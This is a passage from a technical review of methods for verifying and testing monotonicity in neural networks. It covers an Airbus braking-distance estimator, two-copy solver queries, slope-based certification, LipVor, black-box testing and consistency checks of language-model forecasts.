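The network estimates an aircraft's braking distance. It has 15 inputs and two hidden layers, with 30 and 29 ReLU units. Two inputs are continuous and 13 are discrete. Ten of the discrete inputs describe the aircraft's four brakes. Each brake is in one of five modes, ordered from best to worst: normal, altered, emergency, burst and released. For each mode, one input gives the number of brakes in that mode, and another gives the difference between the left and right sides.

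The estimated distance must not fall when the brakes get worse. One state of the brakes is worse than another if at least one brake is in a worse mode and none is in a better one. The inputs do not distinguish the two brakes on the same side, so each side has 15 possible states and the aircraft has 15² = 225. In 10,800 pairs of these states, the second state is worse than the first.

For each pair, the solver receives two copies of the network with the two brake states filled in and all the other inputs shared. It then answers up to two questions about a cell, which is a chosen range of the other inputs:

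| Does any point in the cell violate the requirement? | Does any point satisfy it? | Result for the cell |
|---|---|---|
| no | not asked | holds everywhere |
| yes | yes | mixed |
| yes | no | fails everywhere |

The share of cells where the requirement fails everywhere is a lower bound on the violating share of the whole space. Adding the mixed cells gives an upper bound. The algorithm then splits the mixed cells into smaller ones and checks those, which can only bring the two bounds closer.

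Vidot illustrates this with a simpler network that compares a dry runway with a wet one for different speeds and weights. At first there is one mixed cell, so the violating share could be anything from 0% to 100%. Splitting it into four gives three cells that fail and one that is mixed, so the share is between 75% and 100%. Splitting the mixed cell into four again gives one that fails, two that are mixed and one that holds, so the share is between 81.25% and 93.75%.

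For the braking network, the first round used one cell for each pair of brake states. The second round separated all the values of the remaining discrete inputs, and the last three rounds split the ranges of the two continuous inputs.

| Round | Cells in the full partition | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,800 | 0.03% | 11.57% |
| 2 | 259,200 | 0.45% | 4.11% |
| 3 | 6,480,000 | 1.12% | 1.95% |
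| 4 | 25,920,000 | 1.29% | 1.72% |
| 5 | 103,680,000 | 1.39% | 1.61% |

The whole analysis took less than ten hours on a laptop, using Gurobi, because the algorithm never returns to a cell it has already settled. Judging by the percentages, it examined a little under a million cells over the five rounds, whereas checking every cell would have needed 104 million in the last round alone. The queries are also easier than one might expect for a network with 15 inputs, because only the two continuous inputs can still vary within a cell from the second round on.

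The algorithm, as printed in the thesis, treats every answer other than "satisfiable" as a "no". If the solver ran out of time on the first question, the cell would therefore count as monotone without a proof. A reimplementation should count a cell that times out as mixed, which keeps both bounds valid.

### Can a small violating share be acceptable?

Vidot argues that violations in part of the input space need not prevent certification, because regulators judge the safety of the whole system. If engineers know where the network violates the requirement, they can add a monitor that detects those situations and switches to a conventional function. Vidot also warns that forcing a network to be monotone everywhere could make it less accurate.

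This argument depends on knowing where the violations are, not on their being rare. The analysis gives each pair of brake states equal weight, although most landings presumably take place with all four brakes working normally. The bounds of 1.39% and 1.61% therefore do not mean that about 1.5% of landings are affected, since violations could be concentrated in common conditions or in ones that almost never occur.

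The share also counts pairs of inputs, whereas a monitor receives only one input at a time, the current state of the brakes. To be safe, it has to hand over whenever that state belongs to any violating pair. About 1.5% of the 10,800 pairs is 162 pairs, which together could include all 225 brake states. The monitor might therefore have to hand over far more often than 1.5% of the time, and Vidot does not report how often.

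The size and direction of the errors also matter. A one-metre drop in the estimate is unlikely to matter, but a 300-metre drop could. If the network underestimates the distance for the worse brakes, the crew may believe that the runway is long enough when it is not. If it overestimates the distance for the better brakes, the error is on the safe side. A monotonicity check can't distinguish these two cases. Vidot plans to measure the total size of the drops within the violating cells, which would help assess the size of the errors but not their direction.

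A small violating share is harder to accept in some other uses. An attacker trying to get past a malware detector will look for violations, so their rarity offers little protection. A bank that treats income as a merit owes an explanation to every applicant who scores lower because of a raise, however few there are. It could send applicants in the violating cells to a human, but it would again have to identify them from one application at a time.

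### What formats and verifiers accept

Boetius and Leue show how to use a verifier that accepts only one network and one range for each input. They place a small network before the two copies to generate a valid pair of inputs, and another after them to test the outputs. For the toy loan network, the first network could take two incomes and one debt, then send the lower income to one copy, the higher income to the other, and the debt to both. ReLU units can do this exactly, since the lower of a and b is a − ReLU(a − b). The last network computes f(x′) − f(x), and the verifier has to prove that this is never negative.

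Boetius and Leue's example of monotonicity requires one chosen input to be higher in the second run and lets the others take any values, which makes it strong monotonicity. To get the usual, weak version, the first part has to send the same values of the other inputs to both copies, as in the loan example. Boetius and Leue prove that their construction is correct but did not test it on any networks.

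Merging everything into one network has two disadvantages, according to Roy and colleagues. The verifier no longer knows that the two halves are copies, so it cannot reuse what it learns about one for the other. The merged file is also not the file that runs in the deployed product. VNN-LIB 2.0 avoids both problems. Its developers announced the release in December 2025 on *vnn-list*, a mailing list for researchers in the field. Apart from a line giving the version, this is the full query for the hand-worked example:

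```
(declare-network low
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network high
  (equal-to low)
  (declare-input X2 real [1])
  (declare-output Y2 real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X2[0] 1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] X2[0]))
(assert (> Y[0] Y2[0]))
```

The "equal-to" line specifies that both declarations refer to the same model file. With the type "real", the verifier can treat the network as a function on exact numbers, even though the deployed program rounds. A guarantee about the rounded computation requires a floating-point type instead, and a verifier that supports it.

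The language cannot directly require a real-valued input to be a whole number, but the user can list the permitted values and join them with "or". Ordered-class monotonicity can also be written this way. With 30 classes, the "or" needs 435 alternatives, one for each possible drop from a higher class to a lower one. A verifier may not be able to solve such a query in reasonable time.

The 2026 verifier competition was the first to use the new format, VNN-LIB 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track had a version in this format, and that tools fell back on the older version when they did not support a construct. The extended track included a benchmark on the monotonicity of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, with 31 networks and 50 queries of about 100 seconds each. This benchmark existed only in the new format, so tools had no older version to fall back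 on.

According to their developers, six of the 13 tools entered this benchmark: α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, CORA, n2v and SuperSimple. The first three also took the top three places overall. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. An engineer choosing a tool can take entry in this benchmark as a sign that the tool can at least read a monotonicity query.

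The competition also changed how it checks counterexamples. The inputs must now satisfy the query exactly. If a monotonicity query requires two applicants to have equal debts, a difference in the last decimal place makes the pair invalid. The organisers run the network on the inputs and compare the outputs. If a drop appears only when they allow an error of up to 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count as evidence against a tool that claimed a proof. An engineer could use the same rule to separate clear violations from ones that rounding may have caused.

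### Verifiers that track differences

As with the toy loan network, a tool that bounds each copy separately may fail to prove a property that holds. For example, the function g(x) = ReLU(x) − ½·ReLU(2x − 1) is monotone for x from 0 to 1, because it rises to 0.5 and then stays flat, but separate bounds on the two copies cannot rule out a decrease.

Relational verifiers bound the difference between the two runs at each unit instead. Let x′ = x + δ, where δ is not negative:

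- The output of the first unit rises by exactly δ.
- The weighted sum of the second unit rises by 2δ.
- ReLU never reverses or enlarges a difference, so the output of the second unit rises by at least 0 and at most 2δ.
- So g rises by at least δ − ½·2δ = 0.

This proves that g is monotone without splitting into cases, because the bounds remain formulas in δ. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, uses a similar idea for queries about several runs. It represents the network's values as formulas with shared symbols, so terms common to both copies can cancel.

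For the earlier example f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), the same steps show only that the output changes by between −δ and δ. This doesn't settle whether the output ever falls, so a tool has to split the problem into cases. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, split on whether the difference at a unit is positive or negative, rather than on whether the unit is on or off in one copy. On 817 problems, their tool SABRE solved more and took less time than tools that split on individual units. SABRE is sound but incomplete, so it can report a violation that does not exist.

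All 817 problems concerned global robustness, where the inputs may move in either direction. In a monotonicity check, the direction is known. If only income rises, the sign of each first-layer unit's weight on income determines the sign of the difference at that unit, so splitting on that sign achieves nothing. Units in deeper layers can receive differences with opposite signs, and SABRE's method might help there. For f, which has only one hidden layer, a tool has to consider whether the second unit is on or off.

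Checking properties of softmax probabilities requires another addition, because softmax, unlike ReLU, is not piecewise linear. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* extends Marabou with a two-copy check and a linear approximation of softmax. It applies this method to robustness and fairness, and counts a pair of inputs as a violation only if the network is confident about at least one of them. A lender could adapt this to require monotonicity only for confident decisions. With two classes, comparing probabilities requires no approximation, because the probability of a class rises exactly when its margin does.

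The network can also be designed to make the two-copy query easy. *SMiLE* (2025) describes a network in which a complex part produces intermediate values, and two much simpler parts compute lower and upper limits for them. The verifier ignores the complex part and allows any values between the limits. A proof also holds for the real network, but training may have to rule out harmless behaviour because the limits allow combinations the complex part never produces.

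## Checking the property through derivatives

A two-copy query searches over pairs of inputs. If the score f changes smoothly, an engineer can use one copy of the network and search over single inputs instead, checking the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ at each one. This derivative is the slope of f when only xᵢ changes. If it is never negative, the score never falls as xᵢ rises.

### Why the slope settles the question

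Suppose f is differentiable on a box. Then f is non-decreasing in input i exactly when ∂f/∂xᵢ ≥ 0 at every point of the box. The proof has two halves:

- Suppose f never falls as input i rises. Raising the input by a small amount h then changes f by zero or more, and dividing the change by h keeps its sign. The derivative is the limit of these ratios as h shrinks, so it cannot be negative. At the upper edge of the box, steps downwards give the same result.
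- Now suppose the derivative is never negative, and x and x′ differ only in that x′ᵢ is higher. By the mean value theorem, some point z between them satisfies f(x′) − f(x) = ∂f/∂xᵢ(z) · (x′ᵢ − xᵢ). Neither factor is negative, so f(x) ≤ f(x′).

The second half needs z to lie in the domain, because the engineer has checked the slope only there. Any convex domain, such as a box, contains the whole line segment between x and x′. If the domain has a gap, the score could rise on both sides of the gap and still drop across it.

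The same argument covers input orders that let several inputs move together. For example, one order lets debt rise by no more than income does. Every change it permits combines two basic moves: paying off debt, and raising income and debt by the same amount. The engineer therefore has to check that −∂f/∂d and ∂f/∂a + ∂f/∂d are never negative.

### What replaces the derivative at a kink

A ReLU network has no derivative where a unit switches on or off, because the slope jumps there. *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* (Alif and Afrin, 2026) therefore requires a non-negative slope everywhere except on a set of zero volume. This is enough because the network is continuous. Along a line that crosses the kinks, the network's total change is the sum of each straight piece's slope times its length, so it is non-negative if the slopes are. If a line runs along a kink, the result holds for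 lines just beside it and, by continuity, for the line itself.

*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the Clarke derivative instead. At a kink, this is the set of slopes the function has arbitrarily close to that point, and every value between them. For max(0, z) at z = 0, it contains every number from 0 to 1. A network is monotone if none of these values is negative anywhere in the domain.

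### Finding the lowest slope with a solver

Liu and colleagues turned the criterion into an optimisation problem in 2020. In a network with one hidden layer, each active unit adds a fixed amount to the slope, equal to the weight from the chosen input to the unit times the weight from the unit to the output. Inactive units add nothing. A 0-or-1 variable records whether each unit is active, as in the MILP encoding of a two-copy query, and the solver finds the input with the lowest slope.

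For the toy loan network, the slope in income is z₁ − 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ show whether h₁ and h₂ are active:

| Active units | Example (income, debt) | Slope in income |
|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 3) | 0 |
| h₁ | (3, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ | (5, 1) | −1 |
| h₂ | (5, 6) | −2 |

One copy of this network has only these four activation patterns, while two copies have 16. The lowest slope is −2, so an applicant whose debt exceeds her income can lose two points for every extra $10,000 she earns.

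As in a two-copy query, the solver can stop with a proof as soon as its bound on the answer reaches zero.

The encoding of Liu and colleagues can raise a false alarm at a kink. The toy network is monotone for incomes up to 40,000 dollars. At exactly a = 4, the weighted sum of h₂ is zero, so the constraints allow z₂ to be either 0 or 1. The solver can set z₂ to 1 and report a slope of −2, which the network has only at higher incomes, outside the domain. Alif and Afrin avoid this by moving every counterexample into the interior of its linear region and recomputing the slope there. If the region has no interior within the domain, the counterexample is a false alarm.

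### Splitting a deep network into pieces

With more hidden layers, the slope becomes a sum over all paths from the input to the output, and each path counts only if every unit on it is active. The simplest way to make this linear is to add one 0-or-1 variable per path. By Liu and colleagues' formula, three hidden layers of 20 units would need 20³ = 8,000 variables, and they expect solvers to fail to solve such a problem within an hour.

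They therefore split a deep network into pieces with one hidden layer each, where each piece feeds its outputs to the next, and certify each piece separately. If every piece is non-decreasing, so is the whole network, because raising an input can then never lower any piece's output.

This step loses completeness, so a deep network can fail the check and still satisfy the property. Suppose the first piece computes −x and the second reverses the sign. The whole network computes x, which is monotone, but both pieces fail the check. The method also checks each later piece on a box that covers its possible inputs, so a piece can fail because of points in the box that never occur.

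Requiring every piece to be monotone would also restrict the inputs that should be free to raise or lower the output. Liu and colleagues avoid this by constraining only half of the units at the end of each piece. They cut all connections from the monotone inputs to the other half, so those units can depend on the remaining inputs in any way.

### Training until the certificate passes

An ordinary deep network has no reason to consist of monotone pieces, so Liu and colleagues train the network to pass their check:

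1. Train it to minimise its prediction error plus λ times a penalty, starting with λ = 1. The penalty is the average squared size of the negative slopes, estimated at 1,024 random points in the domain at each training step. For a deep network, they add up the penalties of the pieces.
2. Run the solver on every piece. If all pieces pass, stop.
3. Otherwise, multiply λ by 10 and train again.

Nothing guarantees that the loop ends, but if it does, the certificate covers the whole domain and not just the sampled points.

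With this penalty, the lowest slope was always slightly below zero, so they added a small positive constant b. Their printed formula, max(b, −slope)², would not help, because it gives a slope of −b/2 the same penalty as a positive slope. A reimplementation should use max(0, b − slope)², which penalises every slope below b.

They compared the result with other monotone models on four data sets:

| Data set | Monotone inputs | Certified network | Deep lattice network | Non-negative weights | Boosted trees |
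|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, reoffending (accuracy) | 4 of 13 | 68.8% | 67.9% | 67.3% | 68.5% |
| Loan default (accuracy) | 5 of 28 | 65.2% | 65.1% | 65.1% | 63.7% |
| Chest X-rays, disease (accuracy) | 2 of 4, plus an image | 66.3% | 65.4% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| Blog comments (error, lower is better) | 8 of 276 | 0.158 | 0.161 | 0.168 | 0.176 |

A deep lattice network is built from interpolated look-up tables whose entries must increase in the required direction. The certified networks performed best on all four data sets, but by small margins. They had an advantage on the X-rays because Liu and colleagues also trained the part of the network that processes the image, while the deep lattice network and the boosted trees had to use fixed image features. With the same fixed features, the certified network reached 62.3%, below both of them. The comparison includes no unconstrained network,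 so it does not show how much requiring monotonicity reduces accuracy.

Checking a piece with 100 hidden units took less than four seconds on a computer with 48 cores. The networks were also more varied than those that can be shown to be monotone from the signs of their weights alone. One was monotone even though 42,972 of its 100,000 paths had a negative product of weights.

### What later attempts found

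Alif and Afrin published the most direct follow-up in November 2026. They studied federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared network without pooling their data. Their networks had two hidden layers of 32 to 64 units, and the tasks again included COMPAS.

They wrote an exact check that computes the slope layer by layer, without splitting the network. It uses linear constraints to represent each product of a binary variable and a number, rather than one variable per path. This avoids the explosion in variables and keeps the method complete. But in preliminary runs, the solver did not finish within 90 seconds per rule, even with only 80 binary variables.

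They then tried a second verifier, which divides the domain into smaller boxes and computes upper and lower bounds on the slope in each. With 30 seconds per rule, it certified none of the networks that lacked a monotone design, including those trained with a slope penalty. For the best-trained group, a random search had already found violations of 63% of the rules, so no verifier could have certified those, and the other 37% remained undecided. On average, the verifier proved monotonicity on 25% of the domain's volume for this group and on 15% for networks trained without a penalty.

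These results are consistent with those of Liu and colleagues. Alif and Afrin penalised negative slopes of the whole network, which makes violations rarer but does not make a proof easier to find. Liu and colleagues penalised negative slopes of each piece, so that their networks would pass a particular test. Alif and Afrin suggest that longer time limits, tighter bounds or training like Liu and colleagues' might produce certificates, but they did not try it.

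### Bounding all the slopes at once

The Jacobian is the table of a network's partial derivatives, with one row per output and one column per input. Shi and colleagues compute a lower and an upper bound for every entry over a whole region of inputs, without an optimisation solver. If the lower bound for an entry is positive, that output rises with that input throughout the region.

Their method first runs forwards through the network and bounds each unit's weighted sum to determine whether the unit is certainly on, certainly off or undecided. It then runs backwards from the output, multiplying slopes according to the chain rule. A unit that is on leaves the slope unchanged, one that is off sets it to zero, and an undecided one multiplies it by an unknown number between 0 and 1.

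The bounds lose precision at the undecided units. Suppose the slope J arriving at such a unit lies between −1.5 and 1.5. An earlier method, RecurJac, bounds the result only by the same interval. Shi and colleagues bound it above by the line 0.5J + 0.75 and below by a similar line. At J = 0, this limits the result to at most 0.75 instead of 1.5. If the final bounds are still too loose, their method considers the "on" and "off" cases of an undecided unit separately.

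They tested the method on the Adult data set, where a network predicts whether a person has a high income. For each of the first 100 people in the test data, they varied one input over its full range, kept the others fixed and tried to prove that the score for high income rises throughout. The table gives the percentage of people for whom each method succeeded:

| Input | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
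|---|---|---|
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Years of education | 55% | 58% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Hours worked per week | 95% | 98% |

Neither method proved that the score falls for anyone. In the remaining cases, the score may fall somewhere, or the bounds may be too loose to show that it does not. Real violations would not be surprising for age, which Alif and Afrin left unconstrained on the same data because income does not always rise with it.

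Each of these proofs covers one line through one person's data. An exact check along a line is fairly easy, because a program can find each kink and compute the slopes between them. The bounds are more useful when several inputs vary at once and there are too many straight pieces to list.

Researchers have since applied the same idea to other properties. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) bounds the Jacobian entries of networks that serve as safety certificates for control systems.

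### Visiting every linear region

*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* presents a verifier that checks the sign of the slope in every linear region of the domain. The verifier gives each region a code that lists which units are on. To find a region's neighbours, it flips one entry of the code at a time and uses linear programming to test whether any input has the new code. It adds the new regions to a queue and continues until the queue is empty. In a deep network, it first finds the regions that the first layer creates, then uses the second layer to subdivide each one, and so on.

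The algorithm saves a lot of work by first finding which units can switch within the domain. An example network with two inputs and 20 hidden units has 91 regions on the full domain, but only five overlap a smaller box. The slope has the wrong sign in one of those five, so the algorithm rejects the network and marks that region.

This method is complete for ReLU networks and needs no MILP solver, but in the worst case every unit that can switch doubles the number of codes to test. On some of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden units, it visited about 10,000 regions before finding a violation of a safety property. It is best suited to small domains and networks with few inputs.

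### From sampled points to whole cells

Networks with smooth units, such as sigmoid or tanh, have slopes that vary continuously, so they have no linear regions to check. Liu and colleagues extend their solver check to these networks by dividing each unit's range into intervals and bounding its slope on each interval by a constant. Using more intervals tightens the bounds but adds variables.

*A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks* (Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela, 2024) presents a method, LipVor, that uses the network's weights to compute a limit L on how much the slope can change per unit of distance. If the slope at a sampled point is s > 0, it must stay positive at every point less than s/L away.

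LipVor then divides the domain into cells. Each sampled point's cell contains everything closer to that point than to any other sampled point. If every cell lies within the safe distance of its own point, the slope is positive throughout the domain. Otherwise, LipVor takes a cell that extends too far, adds its farthest corner as a new sampled point, and checks again.

Here is a small example. Suppose f(x) = x − 0.4x² for x from 0 to 1. Its slope is 1 − 0.8x, and suppose the weights give L = 2. LipVor starts with three points:

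| Point | Slope | Safe distance | Cell | Farthest distance in cell | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 | yes |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 | no |

LipVor adds the point 0.75, where the slope is 0.4 and the safe distance is 0.2. The last cell shrinks to the range from 0.875 to 1, but its width of 0.125 is still more than 0.1. LipVor then adds 0.875, with a safe distance of 0.15. The last cell now runs from 0.9375 to 1, and all five cells are covered, which proves that f is monotone.

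The slope of f actually changes by only 0.8 per unit. With L = 0.8, the point 0.5 would have a safe distance of 0.75, which is enough to cover the whole domain by itself. A loose value of L therefore requires checking more points, and so does a slope close to zero.

If the slope is exactly zero anywhere, no number of points is enough, because the safe distance there is zero. For example, x³ always rises, but its slope at x = 0 is zero. In LipVor, the user sets a small threshold ε, and the method rejects the network if it samples a slope below ε. A rejection proves that the score falls somewhere only if the sampled slope is negative.

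Polo-Molina and colleagues tested LipVor on two small tanh networks. The first had ten hidden units and predicted the temperature of a rod from position and time. Both ends of the rod were steadily heated, so the temperature had to rise with time. They chose a run in which training with a slope penalty had not been enough. After 700 iterations, LipVor had certified 66.2% of the domain and found 36 points with a slope below the threshold. They retrained the network with a penalty at those points, and LipVor certified it after 581 iterations. The average error on the test data fell from 0.0166 to 0.0158.

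The second network rated job candidates using four scores from psychologists. It had two hidden layers of five units, and LipVor certified it as monotonic in all four inputs after 423 iterations.

The number of points can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Polo-Molina and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of iterations. For the hiring network, with L = 0.91 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 34,000. With ten inputs and the same L and ε, it would be more than four trillion. The actual number of iterations may be far smaller, as it was with four inputs. However, L also tends to grow with depth, because its formula multiplies the sizes of the weight matrices.

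A value of L that holds only near the sampled point could be much smaller and so allow larger cells. *Trustworthy AI in numerics* (2025) gives a way to compute such local bounds for networks that solve the differential equations of physics. I don't know of anyone who has combined these bounds with LipVor.

### Slopes or two copies?

The methods differ in which networks they apply to and in what a failed check means. A sound proof from any of them holds over the whole domain checked.

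| Method | Units | Complete? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, MILP | ReLU | yes | two 0-or-1 variables per unit |
| Lowest slope, one hidden layer | ReLU | yes, after excluding false alarms at kinks | one 0-or-1 variable per unit |
| Lowest slope, network split into pieces | ReLU | no | every piece must be monotone |
| Bounds on the Jacobian | ReLU or smooth | no | loose bounds at undecided units |
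| Visiting every region | ReLU | yes, with the same check at kinks | number of regions |
| LipVor | smooth | only if slopes stay above ε | number of inputs |

With one hidden layer, the slope query is a smaller problem than the two-copy query. With more layers, it may lose this advantage because it has to represent products that the two-copy query avoids. Zangooei and colleagues needed less than a second for a two-copy query on a network with two hidden layers of 32 units, while the exact slope check by Alif and Afrin timed out at a similar size. The two studies used different networks, domains and time limits, so the comparison is only weak evidence, but it is a reason to try the two-copy query first on a deep ReLU network.

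Inputs that change in whole steps, such as the number of late payments, are another reason to use two copies of the network. An engineer can restrict a two-copy query to whole numbers, but a slope describes only how the output changes between them. The Airbus braking estimator is a harder case because a worsening brake changes several counts at once. Discrete inputs that stay fixed are not a problem. Alif and Afrin handle them by requiring that exactly one category be active.

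The two approaches also measure different things. A slope of −2 over a very narrow range of incomes may barely lower an applicant's score, while a slope of −0.1 over a wide range may lower it enough that she is refused the loan. Multiplying the lowest slope by the width of the range gives an upper limit on the size of the drop, but finding the actual drop requires comparing two inputs.

### Why a falling margin does not refute argmax monotonicity

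A negative slope inside the domain violates total monotonicity. To check whether decisions are monotonic, the engineer has to look at the slopes of the margins, where a negative slope may be harmless.

If every margin of "approve" has a non-negative slope in income throughout a box, no margin can fall, which proves argmax monotonicity. A negative slope doesn't disprove it. Suppose a lender has two classes, and the margin of "approve" is

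m(x) = 3 − max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 2)

for incomes x from 0 to 3. It stays at 3 up to an income of 1, dips to 2 at an income of 2 and then returns to 3. Between 1 and 2 its slope is −1, so the slope check fails. But the margin is always at least 2, so the lender approves everyone.

A two-copy query gives the right answer because it searches for an income at which m is positive and a higher income at which m is negative, and no such pair exists.

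For a ReLU network, the engineer can also fix the slope query by adding the condition m(x) = 0. A continuous margin must pass through zero to go from positive to negative, and a piecewise linear margin must have a negative slope where it crosses. The added condition excludes dips that never reach zero, since these don't change the decision. With more than two classes, m must be the smallest margin of "approve" over any other class. The query can still return a false positive where the margin touches zero without crossing it, which is a tie, so the engineer should run the network on both sides of any point the query returns.

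## Finding counterexamples by testing, and repairing the network

A verifier may run out of time before it can prove that a network satisfies a monotonicity property, as happened on more than a third of the rules for Alif and Afrin's best-trained networks. The engineer may also lack the network's weights. For example, a bank that buys a credit model from a supplier may only be able to send it applications and read the scores. In either case, the engineer can still run the model on pairs of inputs and look for a violation. A single violation shows that the model needs repair. The engineer can then correct its outputs, retrain it, or replace it with a design that cannot violate the property.

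### What random tests can establish

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 pairs of inputs independently and finds no violation. If a share p of all pairs violate the property, the chance of finding no violation in 3,000 pairs is (1 − p)^3000. This is about 5% for p = 0.1% and smaller for any larger p. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most about 0.1%. In general, if n pairs show no violation, the upper limit on the rate at this confidence is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is at most one in a million takes about 3 million pairs.

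This limit holds only for the distribution from which the tester draws the pairs. For example, when the toy loan network is tested on applicants with a debt of 10,000 dollars, 22% of the pairs violate monotonicity if the tester draws both incomes uniformly between 0 and 60,000 dollars, but none do if the range is 0 to 40,000 dollars.

The pairs also have to be independent. A tester who takes 300 random applicants and tries ten raises for each has 3,000 pairs, but the violations may all involve a few unusual applicants. The results then support only the limit for 300 draws, which is that at most about 1% of applicants would lose points from any of the ten raises. If the engineer retrains the network until it passes a set of 3,000 pairs, those pairs are no longer a random sample, and the next test needs new ones.

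Random testing becomes less effective as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a violation occurs only when each of six inputs lies in a particular tenth of its range. If the tester draws all six uniformly and independently, each pair has at most a one-in-a-million chance of showing the violation, so a test of 3,000 pairs has at most a 0.3% chance of finding it.

### Letting a solver choose the tests

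Sharma and Wehrheim found a way to use a solver without knowing the model's weights. They train a decision tree to imitate the model, because a solver can search a decision tree completely:

1. Run the model on a set of inputs, mostly random ones, and record its outputs.
2. Train a decision tree on these records and translate it into a logical formula.
3. Ask a solver, Z3, for pairs on which the tree violates monotonicity. To get a variety of pairs, exclude values it has already returned or force it onto other branches of the tree.
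4. Run the real model on each pair. If the model violates monotonicity too, report the pair and stop.
5. Otherwise, add the model's outputs to the records wherever the tree got them wrong, and return to step 2.

Step 4 rules out false alarms. However, if Z3 proves that the tree is monotone, the search ends without a result, because the model may still differ from the tree.

Sharma and Wehrheim trained nine kinds of model on ten data sets and compared their method with two others. Adaptive random testing chooses each new pair to be as different as possible from the earlier ones. Property-based testing uses a general tool that generates inputs for any property the user writes down. Each method could try about 1,000 pairs per model. The table shows how many models each method proved to be non-monotone:

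| Models | Tree-based | Adaptive random | Property-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 neural networks | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 LightGBM models | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 others | 58 | 52 | 38 |
| All 90 | 68 | 58 | 42 |

The tree-based method was also the fastest, even though it has to train a tree. It missed nine models that one of the other methods caught. Counting those nine, at least 77 of the 90 models violated monotonicity. All nine came from two data sets on which the models were inaccurate, and the trees seem to have approximated these models poorly.

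Some of the 77 may have failed because the requirement was wrong. Sharma and Wehrheim chose the monotone inputs partly from their own assumptions. On the Adult data, for example, they required predicted income to rise with age. Alif and Afrin left age unconstrained because income does not always rise with it.

The two LightGBM failures are the most surprising, because Sharma and Wehrheim had switched on the boosted-tree library's monotonicity constraints, which should have made violations impossible. Only the tree-based method found the few pairs that violated monotonicity. A model whose design guarantees monotonicity therefore still needs testing, because the code may implement the design incorrectly.

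When a model returns a number, not just a class, the tester can also search for the worst violation step by step, keeping the inputs that come closest to a violation and varying them. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, did this with the chess engine Leela, which should give a position and its mirror image the same evaluation if there are no pawns and no castling. On a scale from −1 to 1, the two evaluations differed by more than 0.75 for 0.01% of random positions and for 0.08% to 0.2% of positions from the guided search. The guided search found fewer small differences because it was looking for large ones. The 3/n limit does not apply to such a search, because the tests are not a random sample, so a search that finds nothing is reassuring but gives no figure for the violation rate.

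### Testing language models

The verification methods described so far cannot handle large language models, which have billions of weights and read text instead of a fixed list of numbers, so testing is the only option. The tester first has to decide which texts count as higher than others.

Fluri and colleagues wrote 50 questions about quantities that can only move one way over time, such as the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. GPT-3.5-turbo strongly violated monotonicity on 42% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16%. A violation counted as strong if the rank correlation between the years and the forecasts was below 0.6, where 1 is the correct order. Swapping two neighbouring forecasts in an otherwise correct order still gives a correlation of 0.9, so these figures leave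 out many smaller violations.

They also gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether each should get bail. They then made each record better or worse in ten ways, keeping the suspect's other details the same. In 78 cases (5%), the model's answer was no for the original record and yes for a worse one.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes a more general rule: if event P implies Q, the probability of P must not exceed that of Q. For example, a film that scores at least 95% on a review site also scores at least 90%. Suppose a model gives the first event a probability of 30% and the second 25%. Someone trading at those prices could sell a bet that pays one dollar on the first event for 30 cents, buy the same bet on the second for 25 cents, and make at least 5 cents whatever the film scores.

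In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026), Filbry, Melo and Gal applied this rule to chains of six events, each implying the next. They tested Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-2.5-32B on ten chains, and on ten scenarios for each of two other rules of probability. When they asked for each probability in a separate chat, almost every model violated almost every rule in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked for all the probabilities in one chat, violations across the three rules fell to 10% for Gemini and one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

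These rates are not comparable with those of Fluri and colleagues, because Filbry and colleagues count a violation of any size. A chain of six events has 15 pairs, and the chain counts as a violation if any pair differs by even one percentage point in the wrong direction. The best models available in late 2026 are also stronger than the three tested here and may do better. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven models on a related rule, the law of total probability, and found that two frontier models were within about 2 percentage points of it on average. The errors of other models persisted when the researchers reworded the questions, so averaging several answers would not remove them.

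A bank would normally score each applicant in a separate chat, which is where the models did badly. Scoring two applicants in the same chat might make their scores consistent with each other, but each score would then depend on who else was in the chat.

*Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) asked a language model what would have happened to past loans at a different interest rate. A borrower who defaulted should still default at a higher rate, and the model's answers satisfied this rule in 85.3% of cases. A borrower who repaid should still repay at a lower rate, and the answers satisfied this rule in 99.6% of cases. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the model predicted default for fewer than 10% of all loans. A model that always predicted repayment would score 100% on the second rule and 0% on the first.

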